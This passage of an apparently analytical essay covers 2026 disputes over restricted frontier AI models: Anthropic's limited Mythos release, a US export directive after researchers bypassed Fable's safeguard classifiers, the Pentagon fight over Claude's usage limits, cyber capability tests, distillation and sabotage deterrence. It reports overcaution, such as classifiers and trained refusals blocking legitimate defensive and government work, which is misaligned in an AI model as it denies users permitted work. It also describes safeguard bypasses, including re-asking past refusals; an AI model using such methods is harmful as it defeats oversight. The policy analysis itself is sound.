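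Anthropic expected partners' defensive work to go beyond patching and include penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, and searching compiled programs for flaws. Both require an attacker's skills, so the limit depended on Anthropic choosing partners with little reason to misuse the model and on those partners keeping to their terms.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The slow part was now the human work of checking each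 flaw, reporting it and getting a patch installed.

Even the longer list was short compared with the need. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, because it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But it wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed.

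A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with classifiers, to the public. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement, unless it thought the new safeguards were enough for Fable without fully meeting the standard it had described. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test them. But Anthropic made the decision itself, and no law required it to get anyone else's consent.

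Access has since widened. In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with three access levels that security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar scheme for biologists. The price of the restricted model has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

### Eighteen days in June

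The government's part began with a voluntary scheme. S&P Global (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers could show officials a new model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

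At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

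The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic shut everyone out because the letter took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they typed. Checking logins would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers had built the models into their own software, which might pass on a foreign employee's request automatically.

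#### The company's objections

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the forbidden technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This is what people want from a repair AI. Fable's classifiers blocked many such requests as a precaution, although defenders make them every day.

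Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for bypasses this narrow, no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent process and on technical grounds.

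#### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

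The fear was plausible because Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly and that Fable was safe for the public because of its safeguards. An official who believed both statements and then heard that someone had got past the safeguards had a reason to act before finding out how far the bypass went. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should have expected a government to believe it.

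This supports a short suspension better than the order Lutnick gave. If older models could do the same thing, keeping Fable off the market offered no protection against that technique, though it might have guarded against a broader one that nobody had found yet. The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend. The rule about military intelligence concerns a few named countries, but the order also shut out users in Britain and Canada. Dean Ball pointed out that the administration, which he had once advised, was willing to sell advanced chips to China.

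#### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if nobody hands over the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that at least some members thought the bureau lacked that power.

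Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights. Commerce could reply that a rival may collect enough answers to train a copy (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a close parallel in the export rules. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from one.

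A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Members of Congress had already written to the department with questions about what they called a significant new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began, far sooner than a court could be expected to rule.

#### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed off for a few more days because the government was more willing to trust a list of users than a classifier.

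Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the public version became a slightly worse repair tool. CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

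The company also made four commitments:

- It would give the government earlier access to new models that matter for national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies towards a common, voluntary standard.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for scoring bypasses. The score would depend on how much ability a bypass unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the amount of ability it unlocks. If officials and companies had shared such a scale in early June, they would at least have been arguing from the same criteria.

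These commitments do not legally bind Anthropic, but such commitments are less voluntary than they were. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has ways to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of the second letter, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, after telling officials who the partners were. When the controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic was still working out with the government which of its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could regain access to the model, although no published rule gave officials a say over access.

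### The Pentagon and permitted uses

The year's other major dispute was over what a customer could do with Claude. Most of the facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed it to be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

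In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that kill without a human decision.

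The Pentagon's case was partly about who should make decisions about war. Its officials answer to the President and the voters, and they did not want to negotiate those decisions with a supplier. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to be part of military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Having to make such a call in the middle of an operation would be a serious handicap.

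That is a good reason to buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, went much further. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

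More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

#### Two courts, two answers

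Hegseth had used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might endanger its systems, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The law at issue in California defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the administration had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had not given it a fair chance to respond, and had no evidence that it would sabotage anything. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

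On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its view that Claude was a security risk, MeriTalk reports in *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for, and Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that in its view the law depends on what a supplier does, not its motives.

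Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, not of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, a contractor who refuses the Secretary's demands risks being labelled a threat to national security.

The courts were applying different laws, so the rulings don't formally contradict each other. They also considered different kinds of limit. Lin looked mainly at the two bans, which were only terms in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them, and once the Pentagon had Claude Gov, Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used it, alter it or switch it off. Katsas considered what Anthropic might train the next model to refuse.

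Both of them can be right. A finished model doesn't change by itself, but the Pentagon would want newer ones, and each would come from a company with strong views on how it should behave. The department tests every new model before use, and Lin noted that the department never explained why this testing would not be enough. Tests are good at catching a model that often refuses, but they are less likely to catch one that refuses only in a rare battlefield situation.

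There is little evidence of past refusals. In the best-documented case, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that trained restrictions can get in the way of legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence of how a model adapted for the military would behave.

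For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case.

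Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still use some other AI for the two purposes, because a supplier's terms can keep only its own model out of uses like autonomous weapons. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

### What legislation adds

State laws mostly require companies to explain their safety practices and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois has passed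 a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first in any state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

These duties would not have settled either of the year's disputes. A published framework describes how a company intends to manage dangerous abilities, and an auditor can check whether the company follows it. But the company still chooses who gets Mythos, and the Pentagon still decides whether to put an AI in a weapon.

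*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go further, none of which had become law by early December. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

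The power to block a model would therefore go to the department that used export law to do much the same thing in June. A statute could at least specify in advance what officials have to show. Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which would require the government to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On the public evidence, the June directive would have failed that test.

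Under a rule like Schiff's, Fable would have needed approval before 9 June, and officials could have asked for changes without cutting off anyone who already relied on it. Officials might still have missed the technique that Amazon found. Anthropic, two governments and several private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without preventing the argument that followed.

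### Who could change each limit, and how fast

The quickest changes in 2026 came from people who needed nobody else's agreement:

| Limit | Who can change it | Speed in 2026 | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which organisations get Mythos | Anthropic | From about 50 to about 200 in eight weeks | None in law, though officials have had an informal say since June |
| What Fable's classifiers block | Anthropic | A stricter classifier in under three weeks | Tests by CAISI and outside researchers |
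| Export licence for a named model | Commerce Secretary | In force the same day, lifted after 18 days | Lawsuits and questions from Congress |
| Ban on two military uses of Claude | Anthropic and the Pentagon, by contract | Months of talks, then up to six months to replace the supplier | The Pentagon's other suppliers need not agree to a ban |
| Supply-chain designation | Defense Secretary | Formal within a week of the deadline | Courts, whose rulings took about six months |
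| State duties to publish and report | State legislatures | Illinois's law was signed in July and starts in January 2027 | Votes, courts and any federal law that overrides it |

Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the June letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Courts were slower and reluctant to intervene early. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict would be worse than financial harm to one company. Military Times, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it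 billions of dollars in lost business.

If someone had found a way to turn Fable into a tool for attacking power grids, six months of hearings would have been far too slow. But if one official can impose a limit in an afternoon, that official can lift it just as quickly, or offer to lift it in return for something else. A foreign government would therefore learn little from such a limit about whether American AI will stay within bounds.

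### The temptation to give another order

The Arbital writers saw a similar difficulty in the Task AGI. Its owners can misuse it every time they give it a task, whereas people could misuse a sovereign AI mainly while building it, because it no longer takes their orders once it is running. The moral hazard of a Task AGI is therefore ongoing, and the risk accumulates as the people in charge change. If each of ten successive people in charge has a 5 percent chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent.

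Claude is not a Task AGI in the full sense, but it is a capable general system that takes orders, and the Pentagon's behaviour partly fits the objection. Before the dispute, the department had not treated Anthropic's restrictions as a security risk. It had given the company a top-secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million with those restrictions in place. But users gain more from removing the rules on a system when it is more useful, and the department objected to the restrictions once it wanted to use Claude more widely. Hegseth warmly praised the model at the meeting where he demanded unrestricted use.

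There is no public evidence, however, that the Pentagon told Claude to spy on Americans or to run an autonomous weapon. It may, as its defenders argue, have wanted the restrictions removed on principle, without intending to do either. The episode still shows how a powerful customer puts pressure on limits.

Those who hold the controls also face temptation. Anthropic earns more when it widens access, and it has done so repeatedly, each time with a respectable reason. Officials who can switch off a company's main product can use that power to get things unrelated to safety. Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown could have hurt Anthropic's planned public share sale, giving the company another reason to please the administration.

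A truly narrow system would tempt its owner much less because it has few other uses. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, can't be used to watch a city. The objection is strongest against a general-purpose model limited to a task only by its terms of use, and all the restricted models in these disputes were of that kind.

One remedy is to divide control, so that anyone tempted to exceed the limits needs someone else's help. In 2026 this happened more or less by accident. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic, and a judge stopped the government-wide ban. The arrangement works only if each party can refuse without being ruined for it, which is why Henderson's dissent matters well beyond this one contract. It also works only while someone other than the government owns the model, because a state that trained its own would have no supplier that could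 refuse.

The other remedy is to train the AI to refuse certain orders, whoever gives them. This would protect the public from a commander tempted to misuse the AI, though it would also make the AI somewhat less obedient. The D.C. Circuit accepted this kind of trained restriction as a reason to keep Claude out of defence systems. But an owner who holds the weights can remove the restriction, so the people most likely to be tempted would also be the most able to remove it.

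## How do rivals and later developers respond to an early capable system?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a short list of defenders. By the end of the month, anyone could pay to use an OpenAI model that did about as well as Mythos in the British government's hacking tests. Chinese officials privately came to fear Mythos. After a US directive in June cut off foreign users, one policy researcher worked out what it would cost America's allies to build an equally capable model.

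A company or state that sees someone else reach a capability first has five main options, and it can take several at once:

| Response | What favours it |
|---|---|
| **Match it** by building an equivalent | The rival has chips, researchers and money, and the ability comes from general progress and not from one secret |
| **Copy from it** | The rival is short of computing power but can use the leader's model or hire its staff |
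| **Depend on it** | The leader is friendly, and access costs far less than building |
| **Threaten it** | The rival expects a loss it could never reverse, and it can find and reach the project |
| **Bargain over it** | Each side can withhold something the other needs, and each can check the other's promises |

### How quickly OpenAI caught up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of hacking test. In one, called capture-the-flag, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to get hidden data. The tasks range from beginner to expert level, and models get five attempts at each of the harder ones. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73 percent of the time.

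AISI also builds simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In "The Last Ones", the model has to take over a company's network by completing 32 steps across about 20 machines, including stealing passwords. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Nobody defends these networks and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a success shows only that a model could take over a small, badly protected network once it was inside.

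AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, and Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that day that the model was already generally available. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that the gap is within the margin of error. The expert scores in its article are all consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If AISI tested this way, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72, and each score has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

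A few weeks later AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved at a later stage of its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports much better results for it on the simulated networks:

| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, first version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 | 2, later 3 | 6 |
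| Cooling Tower | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so two equally good models would produce a gap as wide as six against three, in the same direction, nearly one time in five. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

AISI's shorter tasks could no longer show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was better because they were saturated, meaning that the best models scored close to the maximum. Only six of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five.

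The research group Epoch AI thinks this hid a real difference. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, including new ones that no model was close to finishing. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons had found the two models level because they used the first version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5.

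GPT-5.5 also arrived a few weeks later, so these figures suggest OpenAI was a little over three months of ordinary progress behind. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The gap is also mainly in writing exploits. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a lead in finding flaws, the skill a repair AI needs.

The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that those tools had missed and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage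 for defenders lies less in finding flaws than in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

### What a restricted release still achieves

Once a rival sells a comparable model, restricting the original protects people only against attacks that the original can carry out and the rival's can't. Anthropic's restriction gave about three weeks of protection against simple attacks on poorly protected networks. It gave perhaps three months against the hardest exploits, or longer if OpenAI's progress was slower than the trend.

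Attackers who turned to GPT-5.5 still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop one technique that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Even weak safeguards have some value, because OpenAI can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because it runs on the attacker's own computers.

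The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have skipped the restriction, or that the real reason for it was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic could not have relied on the first argument in early April, before AISI had published anything on GPT-5.5, and AISI's later results weaken that argument. A shortage of computing power may well have played a part without being the only reason. Anthropic controlled only its own model, so the length of the delay depended on OpenAI.

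### Chinese fears, claims and test results

Chinese officials see Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They also resent being unable to use it for ordinary work. Anthropic intended the restricted release as a defensive measure, so this is a fairly pure case of the security dilemma.

Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China gave a more detailed reason for concern, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software as American ones. Anthropic's partners learn first about the flaws Mythos finds and can fix their own systems, while Chinese security firms have to search for them unaided. Chinese companies can install a public patch as soon as it appears, so the disadvantage for any one flaw is temporary.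 But Mythos was finding thousands of flaws, and attackers can use each published patch to locate the flaw on unpatched machines.

Chinese developers say they will soon catch up. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which The Next Web describes as "said to rival the best US labs". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says the release suggests Tang may be wrong by only a few months.

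Chinese models are further behind in test results. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones network, it got only about as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network. Open-weight models from most of 2025 trailed by six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed.

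These results don't show that a Chinese company can match Mythos, because the American models that GLM-5.2 equalled all came out before the jump in April. AISI makes the same point, and had not yet tested Kimi K3. But the Chinese models were cheap to use and had almost no safeguards. A full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

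A Chinese equivalent of Mythos could undo Anthropic's limits, depending on how its makers release it. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering restrictions on foreign access to the country's best models. Four ChinaTalk writers estimated the odds of an open release, a staged release that starts with ministries and trusted companies, and a secret model for the state. Two thought a staged release most likely, one thought staged and open releases equally likely, and one thought secrecy most likely. A staged release would keep the model away from criminals for a time. It would also give China's security services some months of access before outsiders get it, which is roughly what Chinese officials fear from the American model.

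### Copying from a model's answers

A company without enough chips can learn from the leader's model. It opens many accounts, sends a very large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The industry calls this distillation, though it has little to do with Drexler's proposal of the same name. Distillation is cheaper than starting from nothing because the leader has already paid for the research that produced the good answers.

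Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google have condemned it too. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut, and an article in Chinese state-owned media that calls it a "back door" the labs depend on. All three American companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses the accusation to argue for tighter controls on chips and on access to models.

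AISI's tests can't show whether copying explains the small gap between American and Chinese models, because they measure what a model can do and not how it learned to do it. Chinese companies' skill at research could also explain the gap, and Anthropic itself credits them with world-class talent. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months or more and thinks it could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the United States stopped both the copying and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic is an interested party, and its forecast combines the two measures, so the forecast doesn't estimate how much copying contributes.

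The dispute has already produced threats. After Moonshot released its model, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctioning developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply. The Next Web reports that officials in Beijing were drafting options such as putting American AI companies on a restricted list. Being listed would have little effect on Anthropic, since it doesn't operate in China.

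A restricted release should slow copying more than it slows independent work. The Chinese technology outlet Founder Park made this argument soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, warning that if companies stop selling their best models, trailing labs won't be able to distil them and will struggle even to find out how the models solve problems.

The protection weakened in June, when Anthropic began selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5. Fable's classifiers block many of its answers about hacking, but a rival could still train a model on the ordinary code Fable writes. If hacking skill comes mostly from general coding skill, as AISI and Anthropic believe, the rival's model would gain much of Fable's hacking skill too.

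### Whether allies should depend or build

Most of America's allies can neither match the best models nor threaten their makers, so their main choice is whether to rely on American companies. Some protested or tried to negotiate after the June directive, but Anton Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, thinks they misread it. In his view, the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the quickest tool. Allies lost access without anyone in Washington having thought much about them. That makes it harder for them to bargain, because Washington was not trying to get anything from them.

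Leicht works out what independence would cost. His project would buy about 3 million top-end chips, roughly what one large American lab already plans to add, and would try to have a leading model within about two years of starting. He puts the total at around $500 billion over four years and warns that his numbers may be well off:

| Item | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
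| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computers to use until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Getting chips might be harder than raising the money. Nearly all of them would come from Nvidia, an American company, and a government that restricts models could restrict chips as well. Leicht proposes that the allies threaten to withhold things American chipmakers need, above all the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia might join, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their security ties with Washington.

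He doesn't expect any of this to happen, and for now he would rather see allies negotiate access and make themselves harder to cut off. But he rejects the popular compromise of a "fast-follower", a national company that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States withholds its best models, a follower can't see the models it is trying to match, and its country remains at a disadvantage. If the United States keeps selling them, the country could buy the better product instead.

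This argument is persuasive about AI that might decide a war, but much less so about a limited capability such as software repair. The leaders' advantage in finding flaws seems small, and a hospital whose supplier has cut it off would still find a model six months out of date very useful. A country may not need to train that model, because it can download one. Leicht grants that followers weaken American companies' leverage a little and are useful where the best model isn't necessary. Repair may be one of those areas.

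### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A state that can't match a rival's AI project might try to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that the possibility of sabotage already restrains the great powers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

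According to the paper, if a state seemed close to building a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would act beforehand because they would expect to be at its mercy afterwards. They could secretly spoil training runs, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance. The paper proposes measures to keep the arrangement stable, such as announcing in advance how a state would respond to particular actions, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what goes on inside them.

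Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not mainly rely on retaliation. As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains, the threat is to stop the project before it succeeds. It therefore matters a great deal whether sabotage would work, and a simple calculation shows how much. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will lead to dominance, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, L the loss from being dominated, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including the risk of war. Attacking is worthwhile if

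q × s × L > C.

Suppose attacking would harm the rival a tenth as much as the loss it wants to prevent. If sabotage works half the time, the rival should attack once q, the probability it assigns to that loss, passes 20 percent. If sabotage works only one time in ten, the rival should not attack even if it is certain the loss is coming.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that sabotage would achieve much. The paper he discusses, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that it would delay a project by at least months, and he isn't sure of even that. He expects sabotage to become harder as AIs take over more of a lab's work and checking. Heavier attacks would be more effective, but firing missiles at data centres could start a full-scale war, perhaps a nuclear one.

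*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that escalating responses are also difficult because an attacker unsure whether the milder steps will work may have to try them to find out, and must be ready to go further if they fail. The most severe responses are attacks on things other than AI. Threatening such attacks deters by punishment, as nuclear threats do, and a state would need to be very sure of its evidence before carrying them out.

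Getting that evidence may be the hardest part. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that AI progress is much less visible than people often assume, so great powers may not know how far their rivals have got or recognise the critical threshold before someone crosses it. Mowshowitz adds that superintelligence is much more vaguely defined than a nuclear bomb, so leaders will be tempted to tell themselves that a rival's project isn't the real thing. States have often let rivals go ahead even with nuclear bombs. North Korea, for example, correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop it.

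Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. States will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a doctrine for it, they argue, and agreed rules would at least make the attacks more predictable. This is a good argument for having the rules, but it doesn't show that rivals would believe the threat, which they must do for it to deter them.

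China's reaction to Mythos gives the theory little support so far. Chinese officials drafted sanctions and prepared for talks, and there is no public sign that they tried to sabotage Anthropic. But Mythos was not a bid for dominance, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a government would respond to one.

### Could a limited project prove that it is limited?

A state that builds only a repair AI would want its rivals to know that this is all it has built, because they might otherwise treat the project as a bid for dominance. It has to lower their estimate of q below the level at which sabotage looks worthwhile.

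From outside, a large repair model looks like any other large model because it needs the same chips, buildings and electricity. Its owner could also start a more ambitious project in the same data centre the next day. Inspectors with access could test the model, but tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the largest token budget AISI tried, so a weak result may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

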